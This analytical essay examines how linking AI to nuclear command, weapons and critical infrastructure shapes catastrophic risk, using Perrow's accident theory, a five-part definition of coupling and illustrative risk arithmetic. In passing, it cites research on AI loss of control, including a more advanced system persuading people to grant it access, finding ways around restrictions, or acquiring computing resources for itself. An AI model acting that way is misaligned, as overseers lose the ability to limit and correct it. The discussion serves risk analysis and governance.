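# How connecting AI to weapons, command systems and critical infrastructure affects catastrophic risk

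## Background: how states decide on force and how conflicts escalate

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and track missiles, and the companies that run power grids and telephone networks have begun to use it to manage their equipment. An AI system can cause large-scale harm only through a connection such as a weapon it can fire, a warning screen that officers watch, a commander who trusts it, or a controller that opens and closes switches on a grid. On one view of catastrophic risk, these connections matter more than the AI's ability. Nuclear forces are the extreme case, because a wrong decision could kill millions of people within an hour and nobody could reverse it. Officers and researchers have also described each step between a sensor reading and the use of nuclear force, at least for the United States.

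### From sensor to launch

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by ensuring that any aggressor would suffer unacceptable harm in retaliation, as Cortino and Murphy explain in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. The threat is credible only if a government can detect an attack, decide on a response and get its orders through. The people, sensors, networks and procedures that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States has 250 separate ground, space and airborne NC3 systems. Peter Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, writes in *On the Precipice* (2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that these systems must ensure the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never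 work otherwise. At nearly every stage, meeting one of these requirements makes it harder to meet the other.

Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a rocket motor. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain track anything coming over the Arctic, while radars on Cape Cod and in California watch for missiles from submarines. Analysts then judge whether the signals mean an attack. In the United States, they look for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, normally infrared and radar, so that one faulty instrument cannot start a war. The Pentagon issued this guidance after false alarms in 1979 and 1980. During the Cold War, the United States also kept the officers who judged the warning in a different organisation from those who would have carried out a strike, which Hays describes as a guard against automatic or accidental launch.

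If the warning holds up, officers connect the leaders over secure lines for a series of three scripted conferences. In the first, they assess the warning data. In the second, they coordinate the response as the evidence becomes firmer, and in the last, they oversee the sending of orders. Only the president can order nuclear use. A military aide carries the strike plans and communications equipment in a briefcase. The president proves his identity with codes on a card and chooses from a library of prepared options. Planners at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, can adapt those options to the crisis.

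The Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into a short encrypted order and sends it by several routes at once. On one route, aircraft trailing long wire antennas transmit very-low-frequency radio signals, which can reach submerged submarines. Crews check the order against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act together to carry it out, and electronic locks on most US weapons prevent arming without the right code. Hays points out that their designers meant these locks to slow the process down.

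Conventional forces go through much the same steps, but people of much lower rank can authorize the use of force. For example, a ship's captain under attack can defend the ship without waiting for approval from the head of government.

### The minutes available

Hays estimates that a state would have 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack, but only minutes' warning of a submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic one. All the stages above have to fit into that time. Governments do not publish how much of it each stage takes, but the rough calculation in the table shows how hard that is. The flight times are realistic round numbers, and the other entries are assumptions.

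| Step (minutes) | Land-based missile | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Total flight time | 30 | 12 |
| Detection by satellite, then by radar | 10 | 4 |
| Assessment and calling the leaders together | 3 | 3 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the leader to decide | 12 | 0 |

With other assumptions, the leader might have five minutes or fifteen against the land-based missile. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) repeats the long-standing estimate that a president has tens of minutes at best and perhaps much less. The largest deduction in the first column is the wait for radar, which cannot detect a missile until it climbs above the horizon. The obvious way for a government to give its leader more time is to shorten or skip that wait, which is dangerous because the wait is also the main protection against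 a false alarm from the satellites.

The pressure to decide quickly comes mostly from missiles in silos. An attacker knows where they are, so a state that waits may lose them. A launch-on-warning posture allows a state to retaliate with nuclear weapons after it detects an attack and before the attack lands. Hays compares this with launch under attack, which he defines as waiting until the first warheads have exploded (other writers use the phrase for firing before impact), and with riding out the whole attack before responding. US plans contain elements of all three, and Washington deliberately leaves adversaries unsure which it would follow. Leaders can wait to use submarines at sea, and commanders can recall bombers. Nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile after launch, so a leader who fires on warning takes an irreversible step based on sensor data and analysts' interpretation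 of it.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and most of it involves no nuclear weapons. It is deliberate when a government chooses to intensify or widen the conflict and knows that the other side will see its action as escalation. For example, a state losing a border war might bomb the enemy's capital to force a ceasefire.

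Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the side that acts does not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. Suppose a navy tows a drifting enemy patrol boat out of a shipping lane and sees this as clearing traffic. The enemy government believes its sailors have been taken prisoner and sinks the tug.

Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. For example, a technician might load live settings instead of exercise settings into a coastal missile battery, causing it to fire into a neighbouring state's harbour.

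The neighbour in that last case cannot inspect the battery's software. It sees only a missile and may well respond as if the attack were deliberate, so an accident on one side can lead to inadvertent escalation on the other. The usual safeguards, such as locks, codes and two-person rules, do a good deal to prevent accidents but almost nothing to prevent incidents like the one with the tug, where every sailor followed orders and every machine worked.

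### Automation, classifiers, language models and agents

Computers have been part of nuclear warning since the 1950s. The American SAGE air-defence network processed radar data and guided interceptors, the first missile-warning radars filtered clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellite systems could separate the infrared signature of a missile from its background. Much of this older automation follows rules written by engineers, such as raising an alert if a heat source is brighter than a set level and moves like a rocket. The same input always gives the same output. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that security planners have historically preferred such systems for nuclear uses because people can follow, predict and verify the reasoning. Rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee, but engineers can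 usually find the faulty rule afterwards.

A machine-learned classifier gets its rules from examples instead. Engineers show it many sensor tracks with labels such as "missile" and "not a missile", and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels. It can pick up patterns that no engineer would have thought to write down. Engineers can measure how often it errs on test data, but they often struggle to explain a particular answer. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack to train or test it on.

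Large language models learn to predict what comes next in huge quantities of text, and in doing so learn to summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. They can produce any text, whereas a classifier picks from a short list of labels. This range makes them useful to a staff officer but very hard to test exhaustively.

An agent is a model, now usually a language model, that uses tools in a loop. It sends a command to a database or another program, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it finishes the task or someone stops it. Military versions exist or are being developed. Tucker (2026) reports on one in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, along with persistent concerns about how to govern such software.

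In public discussion, "AI in nuclear command" tends to refer to all of these. When a minister says the armed forces have used AI in early warning for decades and a critic fears a chatbot in the launch chain, they may be talking about different systems and both be right.

### The civilian systems underneath

Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical plant such as power stations, pipelines and water works. A typical controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a set value and moves a valve or trips a breaker, many times a minute, for decades. An error can burst a pipe or black out a city. Military command depends on this equipment despite having its own bunkers and armoured cables. Bases generally draw their power from the civilian grid and fall back on generators, which need fuel deliveries if the outage lasts. Much long-distance military traffic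 runs over commercial cables and satellites. Hays observes that even airborne command posts, designed to survive an attack on the ground, rely on airfields and refuelling. Damage to civilian infrastructure can therefore weaken a state's command of its forces, whether or not the attacker intended it.

### How far AI has entered nuclear command

Public evidence suggests that AI plays a modest role in nuclear warning and command today. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes US early warning as semi-automated: software detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. The best-documented newer system is Pathfinder, used at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that receives missile warnings. It combines previously separate data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, according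 to a 2021 news report cited by Mishra and Reiner. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They mention cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications as an area where work continues.

More AI tools for missile warning are in development. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was building machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to fuse satellite,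 radar, video and intelligence data on space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. In its notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, DIU asks for alerts with confidence scores that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". The notice is a request for proposals that covers missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear command. However, DIU also asks for direct machine-to-machine links into automated command systems, which goes well beyond improving the displays analysts use.

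Officials have spoken fairly openly about how they want to use AI in NC3. At a conference in March 2025 that Trevithick attended, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed that AI should choose the fastest and most secure route for messages from the national leadership to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict maintenance needs. Some months earlier, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, had said he wanted to bring a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. All three would leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a human. The proposals affect different stages of NC3 and carry different dangers. A fault in message routing would be more likely to delay or lose an order than to create a false one, while a fault in preparing options would reach the president when he has the least time to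 question it.

US official statements about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) have changed faster than the systems themselves, as far as an outsider can tell. Mishra and Reiner point out that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly, while STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress said the command would use it "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Yet Hays finds no explicit US policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. That finding calls for some caution, because the government classifies its rules for certifying NC3 systems and an unannounced deployment would leave little public trace. There is even less public evidence about Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states, and it consists largely of statements about human control.

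Conventional military headquarters have already deployed AI. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System had reached full operational capability. NATO headquarters have used this command software in exercises to follow events and speed up decisions. Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. A war between nuclear-armed states would probably begin in headquarters like these, some time before a president considered a nuclear launch.

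## What coupling is, and how it differs from capability and autonomy

The idea that connections can be dangerous in themselves is older than the debate about AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which over half of a reactor core melted. Four failures combined to cause the accident. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together, they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. The whole core might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours after the accident began.

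### Complexity and tight coupling

In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow sorts systems by two properties. One is whether their parts interact linearly or in complex ways. An assembly line is linear, because a stoppage in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is more complex, because a fault can show up somewhere that seems unrelated. Components that serve several functions and instruments that measure the plant's state only indirectly also add complexity.

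The other property is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, each step must follow the last without delay and in a fixed order. There is only one way to reach the goal, and little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order or find a substitute. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so engineers may understand exactly what has broken but be unable to stop the damage from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its parts interact in unexpected ways, but another teacher can take over a class and a dean can withdraw a bad decision.

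Perrow claims that a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have a serious accident, however hard its managers try to prevent one. He reasons that nothing people build is perfect, so parts will fail, and engineers add alarms and backups to compensate. Now and then, two or more small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw and defeat those safeguards. Complexity keeps operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling spreads the failure before they can work it out. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are very rare. He concludes that people should abandon the most dangerous of these systems, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

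Perrow's claim covers fewer disasters than one might expect. He did not count Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as accidents of this kind, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. Failures caused by such mistakes are far more common, and tight coupling matters for them too, as the dam shows.

Perrow also describes a dilemma in running a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But because the system is complex, the people nearest a fault are the only ones likely to understand it, which calls for leaving decisions to them. He saw no clear way to do both without a massive and inefficient redesign.

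### The reply from high-reliability research

Some organisations seem to run complex, tightly coupled systems safely, which is very difficult according to Perrow's theory. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where young and largely inexperienced crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. Almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. The researchers credit constant training and a surprisingly flat way of working. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt flight operations without asking anyone, and nobody punishes him for being wrong. The reliability takes continual effort. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to crew and equipment were visibly higher.

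This research grew into high-reliability theory, whose supporters hold that good design and management can make even extremely hazardous technology very safe. They recommend putting safety first, duplicating important parts, training continually and letting people on the spot respond to surprises.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) objects that the organisations in these studies were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so there is time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier can delay or divert its aircraft in peacetime, which is when the researchers went aboard. The paper adds that carrier landings have a high accident rate compared with many other high-risk activities.

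They are equally critical of Perrow, who in their view treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy. He was right that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, fit interlocks or loosen the coupling. Dulac and colleagues think simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, with some loss of functionality or efficiency.

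One group of researchers treats aircraft carriers as tightly coupled and another treats them as loosely coupled. Both have a point, because they are looking at different links. An aircraft seconds from touchdown has almost no slack, while the one behind it can circle or fly to an airfield ashore. Assessing each link is therefore more useful than labeling the whole ship. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they call a system loosely coupled whenever it proves safe, because then no safe system could count as evidence against Perrow's theory. A useful definition must be one an inspector could apply before anything has gone wrong.

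### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the record of US nuclear forces. These forces should have been a favourable case for the more optimistic theory, since they had money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents. Sagan examined the alerts during the Cuban missile crisis, false warnings at NORAD and the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland.

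The Thule case shows how a backup can create a new danger. The bomber was circling the base so that, if headquarters lost contact with the missile-warning radar there, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked. If a bomb on board had exploded when the bomber crashed, headquarters could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as it might have in a real attack.

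Sagan found that Perrow's theory explained the record better. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reports his conclusion that the organisations controlling US nuclear weapons had all the characteristics of the accident-prone type. Sagan's conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons: extra safety devices often create hidden common-mode failures, tight coupling means that one failure quickly brings on others, and the narrow interests of the people involved limit what they learn from accidents. As an example of the third, Borrie reports that in the 1970s the Air Force resisted weapons scientists' proposals for additional warhead safety measures because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

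The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion is harder to interpret. In 1961, a B-52 dropped two hydrogen bombs over North Carolina, and one began the process of detonation. Borrie writes that a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion after every other safety system had failed. An optimist can reply that the designers put several safeguards in the bomb so that one would hold. Neither theory gives an accident rate, so the record cannot refute either. Sagan's evidence does show that the safeguards were less independent, and the near-accidents more numerous, than the public had reason to think. He argued that those who believe states can manage nuclear weapons safely forever should bear the burden of proof. That is partly a judgement about the stakes, but it is reasonable when a single failure could kill so many people.

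### How AI researchers describe connection

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) applies Perrow's theory directly to AI. It warns that AI in critical infrastructure often operates in tightly coupled arrangements, where a small disruption can grow into a system-wide outage. According to the paper, more advanced AI would not solve the problem, because systems that learn from historical data may generalise poorly to new situations.

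Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, reached similar ideas from a different starting point. They wanted to reduce the chance of people losing control of an AI system. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would make this possible, what smaller skills those capabilities consist of and how much of each would be dangerous, so Stix and colleagues concentrate instead on things outside the system, which a government or company can change today.

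They begin with the deployment context, meaning what the system is for and where it operates. They count a model in an active targeting system as high-stakes, but not a model that transcribes old documents for a military archive, although both are in a military environment. The targeting model's malfunctions are likely to do more harm, even if they are no more frequent.

Stix and colleagues then consider affordances, the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, and permissions, the authorisations that let it use an affordance for a given action. For example, a model with access to a social media site may be able to read posts but not publish them, because publishing requires permission as well as access. The researchers would limit affordances and permissions to the minimum each task requires, which for permissions is the security principle of least privilege. They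 would rule out direct AI control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

This argument concerns what policymakers can act on now. Capabilities still matter even though they are hard to measure, and Stix and colleagues call their approach complementary. They also expect it to become harder to maintain. Restrictions make a system less useful, so people will face pressure to relax them, and a more advanced system might persuade people to grant it more access or find a way around the restrictions.

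Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a very similar scheme in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review with contributions from over 100 experts. They say the likelihood and severity of a loss of control depend heavily on three features of the environment where an AI system operates, which are criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, such as energy grids or financial networks. Access is close to what Stix and colleagues call affordances, and permissions mean the same in both schemes. For example, an AI system with access to cloud computing might be able to create new computing resources for itself, which a customer service chatbot could not do. Stix is one of the report's writers, so the similarity is not independent confirmation.

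Both groups are mainly concerned with AI that people can no longer control. But an AI system that is fully under control can also do great harm if it gives a wrong answer and someone in a position to cause that harm believes it. Stix and colleagues mention limited time to respond, and they classify disasters partly by how hard they are to contain. But neither scheme treats the time available, whether an action can be undone, or the independence of checks as separate features of the connection.

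### A working definition

An AI system's coupling is the set of links through which its output can lead to the use of force or a change in infrastructure, and how hard those links are to interrupt. An inspector can examine each link on five dimensions.

Reach is the military forces or infrastructure that the AI's output can affect, directly or indirectly. Software that controls one pump might cut off the water to a street, while software in a national control room might black out a country. Reach combines most of what Bengio and colleagues call criticality and access.

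Directness depends on whether the AI's output produces the effect by itself or a person has to act on it first. A person can hesitate, ask a question or refuse. This protection is weaker if the person approves hundreds of requests in a shift and has not refused one in months.

Whether there is enough time to intervene depends on how long the intervention takes. Ten minutes is plenty if an operator is sitting next to the switch, but too little if the only engineer is an hour's drive away. In the rough calculation of missile flight times above, the same leader with the same advisers had twelve minutes to decide in one case and none in the other.

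Reversibility is how far an action's effect can be undone. An operator can reopen a valve, but nobody can call back a land-based missile after launch. Many actions are only partly reversible. Engineers can restore power after a blackout, for example, but they cannot undo any harm to hospital patients in the meantime.

The last dimension is how independent the checks are. A single fault that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards is called a common-cause failure. For example, two officers reading the same faulty screen are not much better than one. Suppose, hypothetically, that two checks each miss one false alarm in a hundred. If they are independent, both will miss about one false alarm in 10,000. But if half of the first check's misses come from a fault that also disables the second, both will miss about one in 200, which is fifty times as many.

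This definition is broader than Perrow's because it includes shared components, which he counts as a form of complexity. Including them makes sense for AI because a shared fault can make a link that looks easy to interrupt impossible to interrupt in practice.

The five ratings should not be added up into a score, because time and a reliable check are each of little use without the other. If a system has several links, the most dangerous plausible one matters more than the average.

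### Capability, autonomy and oversight

Capability is what an AI system can do when it has the opportunity, whatever it is connected to. If an engineer disconnects a model from a network, its coupling falls but its capability stays the same. The two can still affect each other. For example, a very capable system might find a software flaw that gives it a new way to act, which would make the inspector's earlier rating of its coupling out of date.

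Autonomy is how far a system acts without involving its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision separate from capability. A highly capable agent can stop at regular intervals to ask for feedback, while a less capable one can work alone on a simple task. The paper illustrates this with one agent handling the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, at five levels of autonomy. Even so, most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

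Other authors separate autonomy or capability from permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes five levels of autonomy that organisations can choose to allow an agent. At the third level, agents carry out multi-step tasks, but people can still interrupt and reverse their actions. At the fifth, the organisation delegates operational authority to the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes a level at which a system can analyse and recommend but cannot itself cause any consequential effect.

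An AI adviser to a general would have low autonomy, one step above a system that only observes. It could still be very tightly coupled to force, because the general can order a strike a minute after reading its advice. An agent that spends a week running a simulated war on sealed computers, with nobody watching, is highly autonomous but has almost no coupling to force.

Human oversight is distinct from coupling, capability and autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that higher autonomy always means less frequent or weaker oversight. Oversight can loosen coupling only if the overseer has enough time, some information that does not come from the AI, and real authority to refuse. The sailor on the flight deck can see the deck for himself and can stop everything on it. An officer who has ninety seconds and only the AI's summary may have the same formal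 authority, but he has little basis for using it.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the definition to five imaginary but fairly ordinary systems. "High" means the dimension makes the coupling more dangerous, and "low" means it makes the coupling less dangerous.

| System | Reach | Directness | Time to intervene | Reversibility | Independence of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very able model with text output only, in a sealed laboratory | Low: no force or plant | Low: researchers must act on the text | Low: days | Low: they can discard the text | Medium: they may be unable to judge it |
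| Simple rule that fires a ship's gun at fast incoming objects | Medium: targets near the ship | High: no person in the link | High: seconds | High: nobody can recall a shell | High: rule and crew use the same radar |
| Chatbot that a head of state consults in private | High: everything the leader commands | Medium: the leader must act | Medium: hours, but minutes under attack | High: some orders are final | High: no adviser sees the exchange |
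| Maintenance scheduler at a missile base | Medium: readiness, but not launch | Low: crews do the work | Low: days | Low: crews can put a missile back in service | Low: technicians inspect the missile |
| Software that opens breakers on a regional grid | High: power to a region | High: no person in the link | High: seconds | Medium: hours or more to restore power | Medium: separate relays, perhaps with shared settings |

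The first system has by far the greatest capability and the loosest coupling, but "text output only" is a weak guarantee that the coupling will stay loose, because commands to computers are also text. If a researcher pastes the model's answer into a control program, or a colleague writes a script that does so automatically, the model is connected to whatever that program controls. The system's low ratings hold only while the laboratory stays sealed.

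The rule that fires the gun has almost no capability. It only compares two numbers, yet it can kill people before anyone on the ship has reacted. As with Perrow's dam, engineers can understand its failures in advance, but the crew cannot stop one in progress. Because the rule is simple, engineers can list the conditions under which it will fire and test most of them. A more capable system in the same position might make fewer mistakes, but it would be harder to test.

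The private chatbot is the most awkward case. It has no formal permission to do anything, and the leader could ignore it. But suppose he asks whether a neighbouring country's troop movements mean an invasion, gets a confident but mistaken yes, and orders a strike. His officers can check that the order is genuine, but not the reasoning behind it, because they do not know the conversation took place. If they have asked the same model the same question, their agreement will be very little evidence that he is right.

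By this standard, newspapers and human advisers are also coupled to nuclear weapons. Governments have long taken precautions with human advisers by appointing several from rival departments and recording what each one recommends. A newspaper that a leader reads alongside five others would get a low rating for independence of checks, because the others can contradict it. The definition does have a practical weakness, because an outsider can trace a cable but cannot easily measure how much an answer influenced someone.

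The maintenance scheduler is loosely coupled, although its location makes it sound alarming. If it wrongly predicts a fault, technicians open up a missile and find nothing wrong. Two changes could make the coupling considerably tighter. If every base used the same scheduler, one error might take a large part of the force out of service at once. If the software could send commands over a network that also serves launch equipment, it could affect far more than maintenance. An inspector would therefore need to see the network diagram as well as a description of what the scheduler does. Where conventional and nuclear forces share a base, a form of what analysts call entanglement, an adversary might also mistake a burst of routine work for preparation for a nuclear strike.

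The grid software acts as quickly as the gun and affects far more people, but engineers can usually restore the power. The software's danger depends largely on whether a local fault spreads, which researchers study with models of the whole network.

All these ratings assume ordinary conditions. An inspector who visits in a quiet year could find every link loose, even if some would tighten in a crisis. Dulac and colleagues observe that a carrier at war can't delay or cancel flights as freely as in peacetime, and several of the systems in the table lose slack in the same way. In a crisis, the head of state has minutes instead of hours, and technicians hurrying to return missiles to service may skip the inspection that would have caught the scheduler's mistake.

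## The argument that connection matters more than capability

Most people would expect the most capable AI systems to be the most dangerous. The imaginary systems above suggest otherwise, since a rule that only compares two numbers can fire a ship's gun while a far more capable model sits in a sealed laboratory. The argument that connection matters more than capability generalises from comparisons like this. It has four premises:

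1. An AI system can affect the outside world only through some channel, such as a network link, a machine or a person who acts on its output.
2. The means of mass destruction already exist, so linking an AI system to them adds danger even if AI makes no further progress.
3. Weak systems have caused disasters, or nearly caused them, when they had close links to weapons or infrastructure.
4. Governments can see and change connections more easily than they can see and change capability.

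People draw two conclusions from these premises. The first is that AI systems differ in how dangerous they are mainly because they differ in what they are connected to. The second is that governments should work on connections before capability. This advice could be sound even if the first conclusion were false, because disconnecting a system may be much easier than making it reliable.

### Testing the premises

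The claim that an AI system needs a channel to cause harm is close to true by definition, because "channel" is defined so broadly that a counterexample is hard to imagine. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count a person who acts on the output as a channel, so even a model that can only produce text has one. They also point out that two identical models can carry different risks if one runs in an isolated test environment and the other can use software tools or contribute to important decisions.

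But even if every AI catastrophe requires a connection, connection may not explain why some AI systems are riskier than others, just as oxygen does not explain why one house burns down and its neighbour doesn't. Showing that it does would require evidence that connection varies a lot between AI systems and that capability varies less. Sienicki and Sienicki list both capability and access as factors in all four routes to catastrophe they analyse: AI that acts against its designers' intentions, harmful use by people, failures within organisations, and competition that rushes systems into service.

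Nine countries already have nuclear weapons, and any of them could in principle connect its missiles to a program written in the 1970s. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) makes the related point that AI changes the speed and scale of existing risks and the way they interact.

The same reasoning applies when the links exist first and AI advances later. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), considers the millions of drones, driverless vehicles and household robots that people already use. In its scenario, an attacker with very capable AI takes control of such machines around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, an area where about a million people live or work. Some carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks there, while others block the highways so that emergency services cannot get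 through. Nobody has to build a new connection, because a software update is enough to turn existing robots into weapons.

Simple machines have caused accidents and near-accidents. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from equipment far cruder than modern AI, and automated air defences have shot down friendly aircraft. So a system does not need to be capable to be dangerous, but these cases don't show that connection mattered more than capability. Engineers had only weak systems to connect, so nobody knows how a strong one would have performed in the same role. A better system might have recognised the friendly aircraft, in which case the weakness of the system in use was as much to blame as its connection to the missiles.

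A list of accidents also leaves out the successes, such as the relays and thermostats that have controlled dangerous equipment for decades, mostly without incident. Nobody has counted those cases. Somani, Friedman and colleagues warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that the risks from unintended failures rise as AI becomes more embedded in essential infrastructure. That seems right, but it would be true of almost any technology that can fail, and it gives no reason to rank connection above capability.

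Governments can see and change connections more easily than capabilities in some cases, but not in others. A defence ministry can read its own network diagrams and forbid a link to launch equipment. It has no comparable way to find out what a model can do, which is why Stix and colleagues concentrated on access and permissions. However, only a few companies train the most capable models, while any utility, factory or private owner can connect one to equipment, so a regulator might find it easier to monitor ten companies than ten million devices. Governments can also see very little of how rivals have connected AI to their forces.

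Connections can be hard to change once they are valuable, as the case of robots shows. Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, comprehensive restrictions on robots' capabilities that would not endanger economic competitiveness. They recommend designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialised machines over general ones, requiring set levels of security, and banning only the combinations with excessive risks. They also think governments should build the institutions for this now, because it will probably be too late once robots are widespread. Nuclear forces are a much easier case because they have few links, one owner and no customers to inconvenience.

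### A simple model of yearly risk

A rough calculation helps to show what it would mean for one factor to matter more than another. Suppose that

yearly risk = dangerous outputs per year × chance that an output leads to force if nobody intervenes × chance that nobody stops it.

A dangerous output might be a false report of an incoming attack or a mistaken instruction to open fire. The number of these a system produces depends largely on its capability, at least if nobody is misusing it and it is not working against its owners. The two chances depend mostly on coupling. Multiplying the number of dangerous outputs per year by both chances gives the expected number of disasters per year. When that number is small, it nearly equals the probability of a disaster in a given year.

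All the numbers in the table are invented. The table first shows a weak system closely connected to a weapon and a strong one that only gives advice, then shows the same two systems with their roles switched.

| System and post | Dangerous outputs per year | Chance of force if nobody intervenes | Chance that nobody stops it | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, closely linked | 10 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
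| Strong, advisory | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Weak, advisory | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Strong, closely linked | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

The weak, closely linked system causes a disaster about once in 200 years and the strong adviser about once in 100,000 years. This 500-fold difference does not prove that connection matters more, because the two systems also differ in capability. The last two rows separate the effects. Moving the weak system to the advisory post reduces the risk fivefold, while replacing it with the strong system in the closely linked post reduces it a hundredfold. With these numbers, capability matters much more than connection.

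Moving the weak system helps so little because the weapon's alert crew let through only one in a thousand dangerous outputs, while the people who read the advice let through one in a hundred. If the advice's readers were as careful as the crew, the move would reduce the risk fiftyfold, which is still a smaller reduction than the better system gives.

When risk is calculated as the product of three factors, cutting any one of them tenfold cuts the risk tenfold, so no factor matters more than the others by itself. Coupling can be the main determinant of risk only if it varies more between deployments than the number of dangerous outputs does, or if it is easier to change.

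Coupling may well vary more between systems than how often they go wrong. In a sealed laboratory, the chance that an output leads to force might be 0.0001 and the chance that nobody stops it 0.01, which multiply to one in a million. For an automatic weapon that leaves its crew a few seconds to react, both chances might be 0.5, which multiply to one in four, or 250,000 times as high. Two systems that an army would seriously consider for the same post are unlikely to differ that much in how often they go wrong. But this range includes the laboratory, which nobody worries about. The range of coupling among systems that armed forces use is probably narrower, and nobody has measured it.

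Suppose a separate radar would catch nine in ten of the false alarms that now get past the crew. It would reduce the risk from those alarms as much as new software that produced a tenth as many, so the ministry should buy whichever is cheaper. It may also have more confidence in the radar, because engineers can test it on its own, whereas confirming that the software had cut false alarms from ten a year to one would take years of operation.

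The model has a serious weakness if the factors change together. Suppose that a crisis takes up one per cent of the year and that, during it, the weak system's crew miss one dangerous output in ten instead of one in a thousand. If the ten dangerous outputs are spread evenly over the year, the yearly risk rises from 0.005 to about 0.01. But machines, like people, can make more errors in unusual conditions. If half the dangerous outputs come during the crisis, the risk is about 0.25, or one disaster every four years, while multiplying the yearly averages would still give about 0.01.

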